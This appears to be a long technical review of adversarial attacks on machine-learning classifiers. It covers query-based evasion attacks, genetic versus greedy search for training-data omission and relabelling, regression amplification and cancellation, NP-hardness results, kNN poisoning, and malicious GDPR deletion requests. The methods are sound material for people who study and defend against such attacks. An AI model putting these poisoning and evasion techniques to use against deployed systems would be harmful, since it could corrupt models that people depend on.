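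When any wrong label counted as success, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries on ImageNet as the best earlier attack of its kind. It remains a standard test. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that it succeeded on all 100 images chosen from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although a newer method made smaller changes to the images. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, describes it as very powerful.

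Random search may have a smaller advantage when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier attacks in this setting too, but found the largest gains when any wrong label counted as success. *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that random search may be less efficient for targeted attacks than methods that follow gradients. Researchers are still developing genetic attacks on text classifiers, including GAversary, from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

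### Any model that gives scores

Genetic search does not depend on how the model computes its scores, so the same program can attack a neural network, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. Greedy search has the same advantage when it scores each change by running the model, but not when it relies on gradients.

The search may still work better on some models than on others. A nearest-neighbour classifier that counts votes among five neighbours can give a class only six scores, from 0 to 5 votes. Most small mutations leave the score unchanged, so selection has no basis for choosing among them.

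If the model returns only a label, the attack can't use probability as fitness. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead starts by replacing random words until the label changes. It then restores original words wherever doing so keeps the label wrong, using similarity to the original text to decide which to restore first, and runs a genetic search from the resulting text.

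### Searching for several things at once

An attacker usually wants a small change as well as a wrong label. Chen and colleagues combine the two in one fitness number, which includes a penalty for the amount of noise only after the attack has succeeded. The attacker has to choose the penalty's weight in advance. A high weight makes the noise fainter and the classifier less confident in the wrong label.

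Multi-objective search keeps the goals separate. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use it to attack classifiers of loans, network traffic, software and web addresses. Data like these must obey rules. In a loan application, for instance, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, the interest rate and the term. Their attack, MoEvA2, tries to minimise three numbers:

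- the probability of the original class, or one minus the probability of the target class;
- the distance from the original input;
- the total amount by which the input breaks the rules.

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Suppose three loan applications obey every rule. The model assigns the original class a probability of 0.30 for application A, 0.20 for B and 0.35 for C, and their distances from the original application are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.12. A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, since B is closer to fooling the model and A is closer to the original application.

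MoEvA2 first keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, known as the Pareto front. It then finds the next front among the rest and repeats this until the new population is full. If the last front is too large to fit, it picks candidates spread out across the three goals. A candidate that breaks a rule slightly can therefore survive long enough for a later mutation to repair it.

The search starts from identical copies of the original input, so it has no variety at first. Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from random inputs, because the original already satisfies the rules. They ran the attack on neural networks and random forests.

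A large search space is still hard to explore when an attack keeps its goals separate. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) notes that an earlier multi-objective attack worked on small images but became less effective as the number of pixels grew. Like GenAttack, such attacks need to shrink the search space before they can handle large photographs.

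## When changes work only in combination

If every change had a fixed effect on the score, one-pass greedy would already find the best attack, and neither rescoring nor crossover could improve on it. The choice of search method matters only when the effect of a set of changes differs from the sum of its parts. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, measure the difference as

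J(S) = (effect of S) − (sum of the effects its members have alone).

A positive J means that the changes strengthen one another. A negative J means that they overlap or work against one another.

Suppose an attacker is allowed to remove two training examples and must raise the target class's score by 0.50 to change the label. Removing example a alone raises the score by 0.30, b alone by 0.25, and c or d alone by 0.10.

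| Pair removed | Sum of separate effects | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| a and c | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| a and d | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b and c | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| b and d | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| c and d | 0.20 | 0.60 |

One-pass greedy removes a and b, for a total rise of 0.35. Adaptive greedy removes a and then rescores the rest. Because b now adds only 0.05, it removes c or d instead, for a total rise of 0.40. Both attacks fail, although removing c and d would have worked. A beam search of width two also fails, because it keeps only a and b after the first round. With a width of three, it would also keep c or d and find the pair.

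### Similar examples amplify one another

Linear regression shows where such interactions come from, because the effect of removing any set of examples has an exact formula. Hu and colleagues look for the k examples whose removal most raises a regression's prediction at one test point, which is an omission attack on a model that outputs a number instead of a class.

The simplest case has one input variable and no intercept. For example i, let q_i be the square of its x value, and let w_i be its x value times its residual, the gap between its label and the fitted line. If T is the total of all the q_i, Konrad and Kuschnig show that removing a set S lowers the slope by

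(sum of w_i over S) / (T − sum of q_i over S).

The numerator is a plain sum. The denominator shrinks with every removal, which magnifies the effect of the whole set.

An example's share of T is its leverage, h. Take three identical examples with h = 0.3. Removing one changes the slope by w/(0.7T), and removing all three changes it by 3w/(0.1T), which is 21 times as much. Hu and colleagues prove the same relation for linear regression with any number of variables. For c identical examples,

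(effect of removing all c) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch).

They call this amplification. If two of the three copies remain, the line stays close to where it was with all three, so removing one copy reveals little about the group.

| Leverage of each example | Effect of removing three copies, relative to one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.06 |
| 0.10 | 3.86 |
| 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 21 |

Most examples have low leverage. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of fitted parameters, so with 400 examples and ten parameters the average is 0.025. The effects of three identical examples with average leverage are close to additive, but twenty have 39 times the effect of one. Amplification can therefore also come from a large group of ordinary examples.

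Amplification can make one-pass greedy fail when other examples have larger separate effects than the copies. Adaptive greedy is more likely to succeed, but it can also fail. With h = 0.3, removing the first copy has an effect of 1 unit, removing the second adds 2.5 and removing the third adds 17.5. If no other example has an effect above 1, adaptive greedy starts with the copies and removes all three. But if one unrelated example has an effect of 2, adaptive greedy with a budget of three removes that example first and then two copies, for a total effect of 5.5. Removing all three copies would have had an effect of 21.

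Hu and colleagues prove that for any two groups of c identical examples, if the groups have different leverages, some choice of label errors makes one-pass greedy pick the wrong group, even when it uses the exact effect of every single removal. Adaptive greedy also fails in this construction, because its first pick comes from the wrong group and it never reverses a choice.

### One removal can undo another

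The opposite problem is cancellation, in which removing two examples has less effect than removing just one of them. For a pair i and j, let A_i and A_j be their separate effects on the prediction, and h_ij their cross-leverage, which measures how far the label of one affects the fitted value of the other. Let r_i be the prediction for example i minus its label, and u_i the weight that example i's label has in the prediction at the test point. The effect of removing both is

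A_ij = [(1 − h_i)(1 − h_j)(A_i + A_j) + h_ij(u_i r_j + u_j r_i)] / [(1 − h_i)(1 − h_j) − h_ij²].

If the cross-leverage is zero, this reduces to A_i + A_j. Otherwise, h_ij² shrinks the denominator, which tends to amplify the effect, but the second term in the numerator can have either sign and may cancel much of the first.

Two examples might, for instance, have leverages of 0.3 and 0.2 and a cross-leverage of −0.2. With suitable errors in the labels, removing the first example alone raises the prediction by 0.6, removing the second alone raises it by 6.2, and removing both raises it by only 5.7. One-pass greedy would remove both if their separate effects were the two largest. Hu and colleagues prove that they can construct such a case from any two examples with nonzero cross-leverage.

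Adaptive greedy fixes this by rescoring. Once it has removed the second example, removing the first would lower the prediction by 0.5, so it keeps the first. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their cancellation cases, adaptive greedy finds the best set of at most two examples, provided that this set includes the example with the largest separate effect. The proof doesn't extend to larger budgets. Its condition also fails in the four-example case above, where a has the largest separate effect but the best pair is c and d.

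These proofs show that greedy search can fail, but they depend on a conveniently chosen test point and label errors. They don't show how often it fails on ordinary data.

### How often greedy search fails on real data

Hu and colleagues compared one-pass and adaptive greedy on three tasks, with 50 test points in each:

- a linear regression that predicts the strength of concrete;
- a logistic regression that tells two kinds of waveform apart;
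- a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits.

Adaptive greedy had a larger average effect at every budget tested and did better on more of the test points. For the two classifiers, the measured effect was the change in the log-odds of the correct class, so the results don't show how many more labels an attacker could flip.

To save time on the neural network, both methods ranked training examples by influence estimates, and the adaptive version removed five at a time and started each retraining from the previous weights. Removing up to 50 examples for each of the 50 test images still took about 28 hours. Adaptive greedy still did better when the team repeated the experiment with other random seeds, though the share of test images on which it won varied.

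In an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples, Hu and colleagues placed two clusters of 50 on opposite sides of the true regression surface. The two methods performed about equally until the budget passed 50, after which adaptive greedy was clearly better. This suggests that rescoring captured how removing one whole cluster had changed the value of the remaining examples.

The task in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an attacker's problem. The search must find at most 1% of the data whose removal reverses the sign of a regression slope. In one case, 1,000 points had a slope of −0.99, but ten distant points raised the overall slope to 0.52. One-pass greedy picked a mixture of distant and ordinary points and failed, even when it used the exact effect of removing each point separately. Adaptive greedy picked exactly the ten distant points.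 The distant points masked one another's effects, but no ordinary point had a large enough effect for adaptive greedy to pick it instead.

Adaptive greedy search with exact separate effects passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real data. They could make it fail only by building data for that purpose.

Konrad and Kuschnig did find a failure in real data, using a method that finds the best set of k examples to remove from a one-variable regression. The method starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect, gives each example the score w_i + ηq_i, and selects the k examples with the highest scores. The effect of removing them becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. Choosing 100,000 examples out of a million took less than 200 milliseconds.

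They compared this method with adaptive greedy search on seven trials of small loans to poor households. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible effect, although it chose different examples. In the Mongolia trial, however, when the goal was to lower the estimated effect of the loans, an early choice committed greedy search to a worse sequence of choices, and the gap grew with the budget.

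An attacker only needs to change the label, so missing the best set of changes may not matter unless the budget is tight. The exact method can't replace search in most attacks because it depends on the ratio formula, which general nonlinear models lack.

### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Greedy search's 63% guarantee depends on submodularity, or diminishing returns. Formally, a score f is submodular if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any change z outside Y,

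f(X ∪ {z}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {z}) − f(Y).

The score must also be monotone, which means that adding a change never lowers it. Let OPT be the gain from the best set of k changes. Adding all k of them to the attacker's current set would close the remaining gap to OPT. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it. Greedy search picks a change that does at least as well. After k steps, no more than (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains, and greedy search has achieved at least

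1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of OPT. This is 75% for a budget of two and 64% for a budget of 20. It falls towards 1 − 1/e as the budget grows.

The four-example case isn't submodular, because removing d adds 0.10 at the start but 0.50 once c has been removed. Greedy search reaches 0.40 there, less than the 0.45 the guarantee would require. In general, changes that amplify each other violate submodularity, and changes that cancel each other violate monotonicity.

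Lei and colleagues needed strong assumptions to prove that attacks on text classifiers are submodular. One proof covers a convolutional network that has non-negative output weights, reads the text in non-overlapping windows, and lacks the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities. The attacker may use only substitutes that don't lower any filter's response. Each filter passes on only its strongest response, so a second word that activates the same filter adds little. The other proof covers a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, whereas the recurrent network in their experiments had 512.

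Lei and colleagues' word-replacement attack uses the gradient to choose up to five words, tries every combination of their substitutes, and keeps the best result. On a convolutional network that detects fake news, with up to 20% of words open to change, it succeeded 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for greedy search one word at a time. Interactions between words may not explain the whole difference, because the network randomly switched off some of its units during the test. Lei and colleagues think this noise made the effect of a single word hard to detect.

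Hu and colleagues argue that the effect of removing training examples is very unlikely to be submodular. They approximate the effect of removing a set by adding up the separate influence estimates and a term b_ij for each ordered pair of examples. This approximation is submodular only if b_ij + b_ji is zero or negative for every pair. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that every pair meets this condition is at most 1 in 2^(n/2), where n is an even number of training examples. With 400 examples, that is about 6 × 10^−61. The calculation applies only to the approximation, but because the approximation takes some account of interactions, Hu and colleagues infer that the true effect is also unlikely to be submodular.

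Greedy search can still do well without submodularity, as the regression tests show. A weaker guarantee uses the submodularity ratio, γ. For a group of up to k changes, the sum of their separate gains is divided by their joint gain, and γ is the smallest result over all such groups and the relevant starting sets. A submodular score has γ = 1, and γ gets closer to zero as changes amplify each other more strongly. In the regression problem described next, greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score.

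### An evolutionary search with a similar guarantee

*Subset Selection by Pareto Optimization* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2015) proves that an evolutionary search can match the best guarantee known for greedy search. The problem is to choose the k of n variables that best predict another variable in a linear regression. The paper's method, POSS, treats accuracy and small size as separate goals, and stores at most one set of each size. In each round, it picks a stored set at random and, without crossover, adds or drops each variable with probability 1/n. It keeps the new set unless a stored set is at least as good on both goals and better on one. When it keeps a new set, it discards any stored sets that are no better on either goal.

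The theorem is about R², the share of the variance that the chosen variables explain. POSS finds a set with at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible R², and the expected number of evaluations is at most 2ek²n.

The proof shows that random mutation eventually makes moves as good as greedy search does. At any time, POSS has a stored set that meets the guarantee for some number of greedy steps. Each round picks this set with probability at least 1/(2k). Mutation then adds the most useful variable and changes nothing else with probability at least 1/(en). One step therefore takes at most 2ekn rounds on average, and the guarantee needs k steps.

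For a choice of 20 out of 400, this theoretical limit is about 870,000 evaluations, compared with 7,810 for adaptive greedy. Actual runs needed fewer evaluations. With k = 8 on their two largest datasets, Qian and colleagues found that POSS overtook greedy search after 14% and 23% of the limit, or roughly six and ten times as many evaluations as greedy search used. POSS achieved a higher average R² than greedy search on all 12 datasets, but often only slightly. It scored 0.7265 compared with 0.7001 on one dataset, and 0.7437 compared with 0.7429 on another.

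The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for attacks. R² never falls when a regression gains a variable, but removing another training example can undo part of an attack. The theorem also assumes exact scores, but retraining a neural network gives a slightly different score each time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pareto Optimization with Robust Evaluation for Noisy Subset Selection* that a fixed percentage error in the scores can reduce the guarantees for both greedy search and POSS to a fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A variant of POSS that discards a set only when another beats it by a clear margin has a much stronger guarantee.

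An attacker who can't predict the victim's exact weights may want a set of removals that works on several possible versions of the victim. In *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization*, Bian, Zhou and Qian (2022) study the general problem of choosing one set that does well under several objectives. For monotone objectives, they again prove similar guarantees for greedy and evolutionary search.

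A valid guarantee can be too weak to help. In the four-example case, the separate effects of c and d add up to 0.20 and their joint effect is 0.60, so γ is at most one-third. A guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) would then ensure no more than 28% of 0.60, or 0.17, which is less than the 0.30 achieved by removing a alone. An evolutionary search can therefore match greedy search's guarantee and still miss c and d, the pair that greedy search also misses.

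### When crossover finds the missing pair

Qian and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the genetic omission attack that Barash and colleagues designed, which keeps every set the same size and relies on crossover. Suppose its population includes the parents {a, c} and {b, d}, with scores of 0.40 and 0.35. Crossover pools the four examples and draws two at random. One of the six possible pairs is {c, d}, so a child has a one-in-six chance of being the successful attack. Among 20 children, the chance that at least one succeeds is

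1 − (5/6)^20 ≈ 97%.

Crossover can find the pair c and d even though each looks weak separately. With only four examples, however, testing all six pairs would take less computation.

A child is much less likely to contain both c and d when the attacker removes 20 of 400 examples. Two random parents contain both c and d between them only about 0.9% of the time. When they do, their combined pool usually holds about 39 examples, and a child of 20 inherits both about a quarter of the time. The overall chance is 1 in 420, the same as for 20 examples drawn at random, because mixing two random sets produces another random set.

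Crossover becomes useful once selection has made c and d more common. If half the candidates contained c and, independently, half contained d, two random parents would have both changes between them 56% of the time. Selection can make c and d more common only if each raises the score on its own. Here each adds 0.10, but a and b add more, so selection favours a and b more strongly.

A genetic attack may try enough sets to find a single pair by chance. It might score about 1,200 sets, and if these were random sets of 20, the chance that at least one contained both c and d would be 94%. Testing every pair separately would take 79,800 retrainings. But a random set of 20 contains all five members of a particular group only about once in 5.4 million draws, so genetic search is unlikely to assemble a group of that size unless parts of it already raise the score. Near-identical examples meet this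 condition, because removing the first has some effect and removing each further one adds more.

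## Comparing the two methods on training data

Barash and colleagues used both greedy and genetic search to choose a few training examples to remove so that the retrained victim would put one target sample in the target class. Their earlier workshop paper, *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (2020), introduced the omission attack and reported that it succeeds against any kind of classifier. In the 2021 study, however, even genetic search, the strongest method, succeeded between 58% and 100% of the time, depending on the victim and the data.

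### Three ways to choose what to remove

The nearest-point rule is the simplest of the three attacks. The attacker measures the distance from the target sample to every training example, ignores those already in the target class, and removes the closest of the rest until the budget runs out. With 400 training examples, this takes at most 400 distance calculations. It requires no training, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's configuration.

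Greedy and genetic search both need a model to score candidates. In the white-box experiments, this model is a surrogate with exactly the victim's configuration. The greedy attack is adaptive and removes one training example at a time, while the genetic attack evolves whole sets of examples to remove.

The budget is at most the square root of the number of training examples. This allows 20 removals from 400 examples, or 5%, but only 223 from 50,000, or less than 0.5%. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether either search would work on a large dataset, where each retraining takes longer and the attacker controls a smaller share of the data.

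### Why removing nearby examples should work

Barash and colleagues support the attack with a theorem in a simplified version of agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Given enough examples from some distribution, an agnostic PAC learner must, with high probability, come close to the lowest error that any classifier of its type can achieve on that distribution. Under the theorem, the omission attack succeeds with high probability against any such learner, for suitable dataset sizes and distributions.

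The intuition is that the learner sees only the data that the attacker leaves. Suppose most examples around the target sample belong to its true class. If the attacker deletes the examples there that don't carry the target class, the remaining data look like a sample from a distribution in which that region belongs to the target class. A good learner helps the attacker because it fits this apparent distribution.

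The theorem needs conditions on the data because the region has to be small enough to clear within the deletion budget, but large enough that errors there would exceed what the learner's guarantee allows. Deleting 20 of 400 examples can clear a region that holds 5% of the data. If the guarantee allows an excess error of 6%, the learner can fail to predict what the attacker wants throughout that region and still meet the guarantee.

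This supports the nearest-point rule fairly directly, but it gives no reason to prefer genetic search to greedy search, because the argument only requires that the attacker clear the region, no matter how they choose the examples.

### The white-box results

Genetic search achieved these success rates:

| Training data | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Neural networks | 100% |
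| MNIST digits | Naive Bayes | 100% |
| IMDB film reviews | Text classifier | 80% |
| Synthetic data | KNN | 99% |
| Synthetic data | Neural network | 88% |
| Synthetic data | SVM | 87% |
| Synthetic data | Decision tree | 85% |
| Synthetic data | Naive Bayes | 58% |

The attack clearly works on several kinds of classifier, but the claim that genetic search dominates greedy search has much weaker support. The only printed comparison is on the synthetic neural network, where genetic search succeeded 88% of the time and greedy search 86%, or 44 and 43 of the stated 50 runs.

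If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends from 11 points in favour of greedy search to 15 points in favour of genetic search. The study would have needed about 4,400 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

Using the same target samples for both methods would reduce the number of runs needed. Some samples are much easier to attack than others, so if the methods attack different samples, one may get easier cases. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that difficulty varies substantially between samples for attacks that alter training images, and the same is probably true for attacks that omit training images.

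The number of runs is unclear. A success rate over 50 runs must be a multiple of 2%, but the table includes 99%, 87% and 85%. These rates are all possible with 100 runs, so perhaps some experiments were repeated more often than others.

The comparison in the main text also does not hold the number of retrainings equal. Greedy search needs 7,810 retrainings, so a two-point lead for genetic search would be impressive if it had used a tenth as many, but not if it had used ten times as many.

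The fitness formula also has a problem. As printed, it scores a model trained on the removed examples, when it should score one trained on the examples that remain. This is probably a notation error, since it's hard to see how a search that scored the wrong model could succeed every time on MNIST. Anyone who reimplements the attack has to correct the formula first.

The perfect scores on MNIST don't help distinguish the methods either, because no method can score above 100%. A smaller budget, such as five removals, would be more informative.

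The evidence that genetic search beats the nearest-point rule is stronger. Against naive Bayes, genetic search succeeded 58% of the time on synthetic data, compared with 17% for the rule, and 100% of the time on MNIST, compared with 80%. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. So scoring removals with a model of the right type is worth the trouble against at least one kind of victim, though greedy search might have achieved the same gain.

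### Why naive Bayes resisted on one dataset

Naive Bayes appeared robust on the synthetic data, but on MNIST genetic search succeeded against it every time and the nearest-point rule succeeded four times in five. Both experiments used the same type of classifier, so its resistance on the synthetic data must have come largely from the data itself.

The way naive Bayes works suggests a reason, though Barash and colleagues' figures don't establish it. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, the usual version for numerical data, summarises each class by the mean and variance of each feature. It gives no extra weight to examples near the target sample. If a class has 200 examples and the attacker removes 20 of them, the class mean moves by one-ninth of the distance between the old mean and the mean of the removed group.

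Removing examples farther from the target can also work better than removing the nearest ones. Suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution within the original class, and the target sample lies one standard deviation above the mean. Removing the tenth of the class closest to the target lowers the class's estimated density there by about 11%. Removing the highest tenth lowers it by about 28%, because these examples pull the mean further towards the target and also widen the estimated spread. A search that scores removals with a naive Bayes model can find these more effective removals, while a rule based on distance from the target can't. This would explain why genetic search did so much better than the nearest-point rule on the synthetic data.

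On MNIST, naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of 784 pixels, so small effects can build up. If the probability falls by 11% at each of 100 pixels, the product shrinks by a factor of more than 100,000. The attacker may also have a larger gap between the classes to overcome, which could offset this effect.

Removing a single training image could have a very large effect when some pixels are rarely lit. If a pixel is lit in only one of a class's training images, removing that image leaves the pixel with no variance in that class. The classifier then treats any image with that pixel lit as almost impossible for the class. Retraining naive Bayes on pixels with more or less variation would test this explanation.

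Naive Bayes has also proved vulnerable to other attacks. *Outlier Oriented Poisoning Attack* describes an untargeted attack that poisoned 15% of the Iris dataset, a small collection of flower measurements. Among the classifiers tested, accuracy fell most for Gaussian naive Bayes (56.07%) and KNN (22.81%).

### Nearest-neighbour victims need little search

Genetic search's 99% success rate against KNN is less impressive than it looks, because with two classes the attacker can calculate the smallest successful removal directly. Take a classifier that counts votes among five neighbours, and let T stand for an example of the target class and N for an example of the other class. Suppose the target sample's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are

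N N T N N N T N T.

The target class needs three votes, so its third-nearest example has to be among the five that vote. Six N's are closer than that example and only two can stay, so the attacker has to remove four. Removing the nearest four N's leaves T N T N T, and the target class wins by three votes to two.

The same reasoning applies to any odd number of neighbours. As long as the attacker uses the victim's distance measure, the nearest-point rule finds an attack of the smallest possible size, so greedy and genetic search can't improve on it and do unnecessary work to find it. Greedy search may also do poorly at the start, because removing one N often leaves the vote count unchanged.

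Inserting examples is harder when the attacker has several target samples. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2023) considers an attacker who knows the training data, the number of neighbours and the distance measure. The attacker wants to change the labels of as many samples in a chosen pool as possible.

In a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, each target sample has a ball around it that reaches as far as its nearest training example. A new example inside the ball becomes the nearest neighbour and decides the label. The best place for a single new example is the point inside the most balls, and finding it is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from maximum independent set, the NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. It assigns a ball to each vertex and each edge so that the balls of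 two joined vertices and of the edge between them overlap in pairs but never all three at once. A point inside the most balls then identifies the largest set of unjoined vertices.

The construction uses one dimension for each vertex, so it doesn't rule out efficient attacks on data with few features. It also doesn't apply to a single target sample. With only one target, the attacker can insert copies of it with the desired label, and needs at most three to form a majority among five neighbours.

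Vartanian and colleagues find good positions by looking for pairs of overlapping balls, then groups of three, and so on. If a group has no common point, no larger group that contains it has one either, so the search can skip all of those. To insert several examples, they use greedy search, which takes the best position each time and recalculates. If every step finds the best position, greedy search changes at least

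(1 − 1/e) / k′

as many labels as the best attack, where k′ is half the number of neighbours, rounded up. This is 63% with one neighbour, for the same reason as in the submodular case: two new examples that cover the same target sample are worth no more than one. With five neighbours, the guarantee is only 21%, because a sample may need three new examples nearby before its label changes, and the first two achieve nothing by themselves.

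As a defence, reducing the number of dimensions in MNIST before classification lowered the attack's average effectiveness by as much as 26% and raised the classifier's ordinary error by less than 1%.

### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Barash and colleagues fix the budget and measure how often an attack succeeds. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, instead fix the outcome and look for the fewest training examples that would have to be removed to produce it. Their work is meant for people who want to contest a classifier's decision, such as a student given a poor mark by an automated essay grader. If the mark depends on a handful of doubtful training examples, the student has grounds to challenge it.

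The simpler algorithm is a one-pass greedy search that uses influence estimates. It adds up the largest estimated effects until the total crosses the decision threshold.

The second algorithm starts with the set that the first one found. It estimates the model's weights without those examples, recalculates their influence, and looks for a smaller set among them that would still flip the prediction. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average. Unlike adaptive greedy search, this algorithm prunes a large set. It can never add an example that the first pass left out, so it can miss a group whose members look weak individually.

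*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) examines how many examples the attacker would have to relabel, again using a one-pass greedy search with influence estimates. Both papers test logistic regression on text represented either as word counts that ignore word order or as numerical summaries from the language model BERT. The table shows the average number of examples in the removal sets and the share of all test cases that actually changed label after retraining.

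| Dataset | Features | Removal set, one pass | Removal set, after pruning | Flipped by removal | Flipped by relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 72% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 484 | 303 | 72% | 73% |
| Essays | Word counts | 352 | 134 | 11% | 40% |
| Essays | BERT | 484 | 135 | 8% | 39% |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 808 | 415 | 60% | 87% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 546 | 239 | 44% | 86% |
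| Tweets | Word counts | 345 | 177 | 91% | 75% |
| Tweets | BERT | 858 | 569 | 68% | 68% |

Recalculating the influence took a couple of extra passes and made the removal sets between 34% and 72% smaller on these datasets. That gain is much larger than the two-point difference between genetic and greedy search in the omission study. An attacker who has only tried one-pass greedy search should probably try recalculating the influence before building a genetic search.

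The averages are also well above the budgets that Barash and colleagues allow. The hate-speech data in the relabelling study had 9,632 training examples, which would give a square-root budget of 98, while the averages for removal on the same collection were 415 and 239. However, Yang, Jain and Wallace found many predictions that would change after a few dozen removals. In one case, a classifier had wrongly labelled a film review negative, and removing a single training example reversed the prediction. The review praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", and the training example was a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs.

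The size of the removal set tends to grow with the classifier's confidence, but in both studies some confident predictions depended on only a few examples.

Relabelling usually needs fewer changes than removal because each change has a larger effect on the weights. In logistic regression, let p be the model's probability that an example has label 1, and let y be its actual label, 0 or 1. Removing the example removes its contribution to the gradient, which is proportional to |p − y|. Relabelling it also adds a contribution of 1 − |p − y| in the opposite direction, so the total change is 1 on the same scale. Relabelling therefore has about ten times the effect of removal when the model already fits the example well, with |p − y| = 0.1, but nearly the same effect when the model fits it badly, with |p − y| = 0.9.

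On film reviews, Yang, Xu and Yu's algorithm found a set of examples to relabel for every test case, but only 72% or 73% of the predictions changed after retraining. For the rest, the estimates of the examples' influence were too high. These results don't support the paper's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the examples can always flip a prediction. The search takes less than a third of a second for each test case, so an attacker would have time to check the result by retraining and relabel more examples if the prediction hadn't changed.

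### How far greedy search is from the best answer

None of these algorithms shows whether a smaller set exists. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest set of labels to change is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers with two classes. They count an attack as successful if some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the target sample the desired class.

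Their proof turns a graph into training data. Each vertex becomes an example with one label, and each edge an example with the other. They place the target sample so that any linear classifier that gives it the desired class must misclassify the example for each edge or for at least one of that edge's two ends. The smallest number of label changes then equals the size of the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge, and finding that size is a standard NP-complete problem.

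The result also holds for omission if the definition of success stays the same. For any linear classifier the attacker aims for, the examples the classifier misclassifies are exactly the ones the attacker must relabel, or must remove if deletion is the only option. The smallest attack is therefore the same size in both cases.

This definition favours the attacker because several linear classifiers may fit the altered data, and the victim's training procedure might choose one that still labels the target sample correctly. It is also why relabelling and removal can be equally powerful here, but not in logistic regression, where every example affects the weights even if the model already classifies it correctly.

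For practical use, Gupta and colleagues calculate a range for the fewest changes an attack needs. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the answers. This sum can't be too high, because the best attack on the full dataset also solves the problem within each part, so no part can need more changes than that attack makes there. A modified training procedure gives the upper limit. Over 15 public datasets, the average number of changes needed was as low as 3% of the training examples. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, relabelling two images of a 0 as a 4 was enough to let a linear classifier misclassify another 0 as a 4.

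A lower limit on the number of changes an attack needs helps in judging search methods. If greedy search finds an attack with 12 changes and the lower limit is 10, genetic search can use at most two fewer. A comparison of greedy and genetic omission attacks could report this gap alongside the success rates, at least for linear classifiers.

### Deletion requests as a way to omit data

An omission attacker needs a way to remove examples from the victim's training data. Privacy law may provide one, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine unlearning researchers develop ways to remove an example's influence from a trained model. The most exact way is to retrain without the example, which is what an omission attacker wants the victim to do.

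Zhao and colleagues described malicious requests of this kind in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (2023). According to the survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), their static attack submits all the requests at once. It represents each possible deletion with a yes-or-no variable, which makes the problem too hard to solve directly. Their sequential attack spreads the requests over time and plans their order and timing.

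Sending requests over time lets the attacker see how each deletion changes the model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) measures how much this helps. Its attacker tries to lower a network's overall accuracy rather than change one label, but faces the same choice between fixing the list of deletions in advance and rescoring as the model changes.

In one experiment, networks were trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then retrained after each of nine batches of 1,000 images was deleted. The images were ranked by their approximate Shapley value, which is an image's average contribution to accuracy over all possible subsets of the training data. The original accuracy was about 88%. Deleting images at random reduced it to 83.2%, following a fixed Shapley ranking reduced it to 81.6%, and recalculating the ranking during the deletions reduced it to 62.7%.

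Rescoring made almost no difference when the attacker ranked images by how well the network fitted them, or by how easily an outsider could tell that they were in the training data. These rankings don't measure an image's contribution to accuracy, so updating them doesn't bring the attacker much closer to the goal.

Yet Cianfarani and Cohen also prove that an ideal attacker with the full training data gains nothing from watching the model change if the victim retrains from scratch. The final model depends only on which examples were removed, not on the order of removal, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the best set in advance. The experiment is compatible with the theorem because no real attacker can do this, and rescoring makes up for scores that go out of date as more examples are removed.

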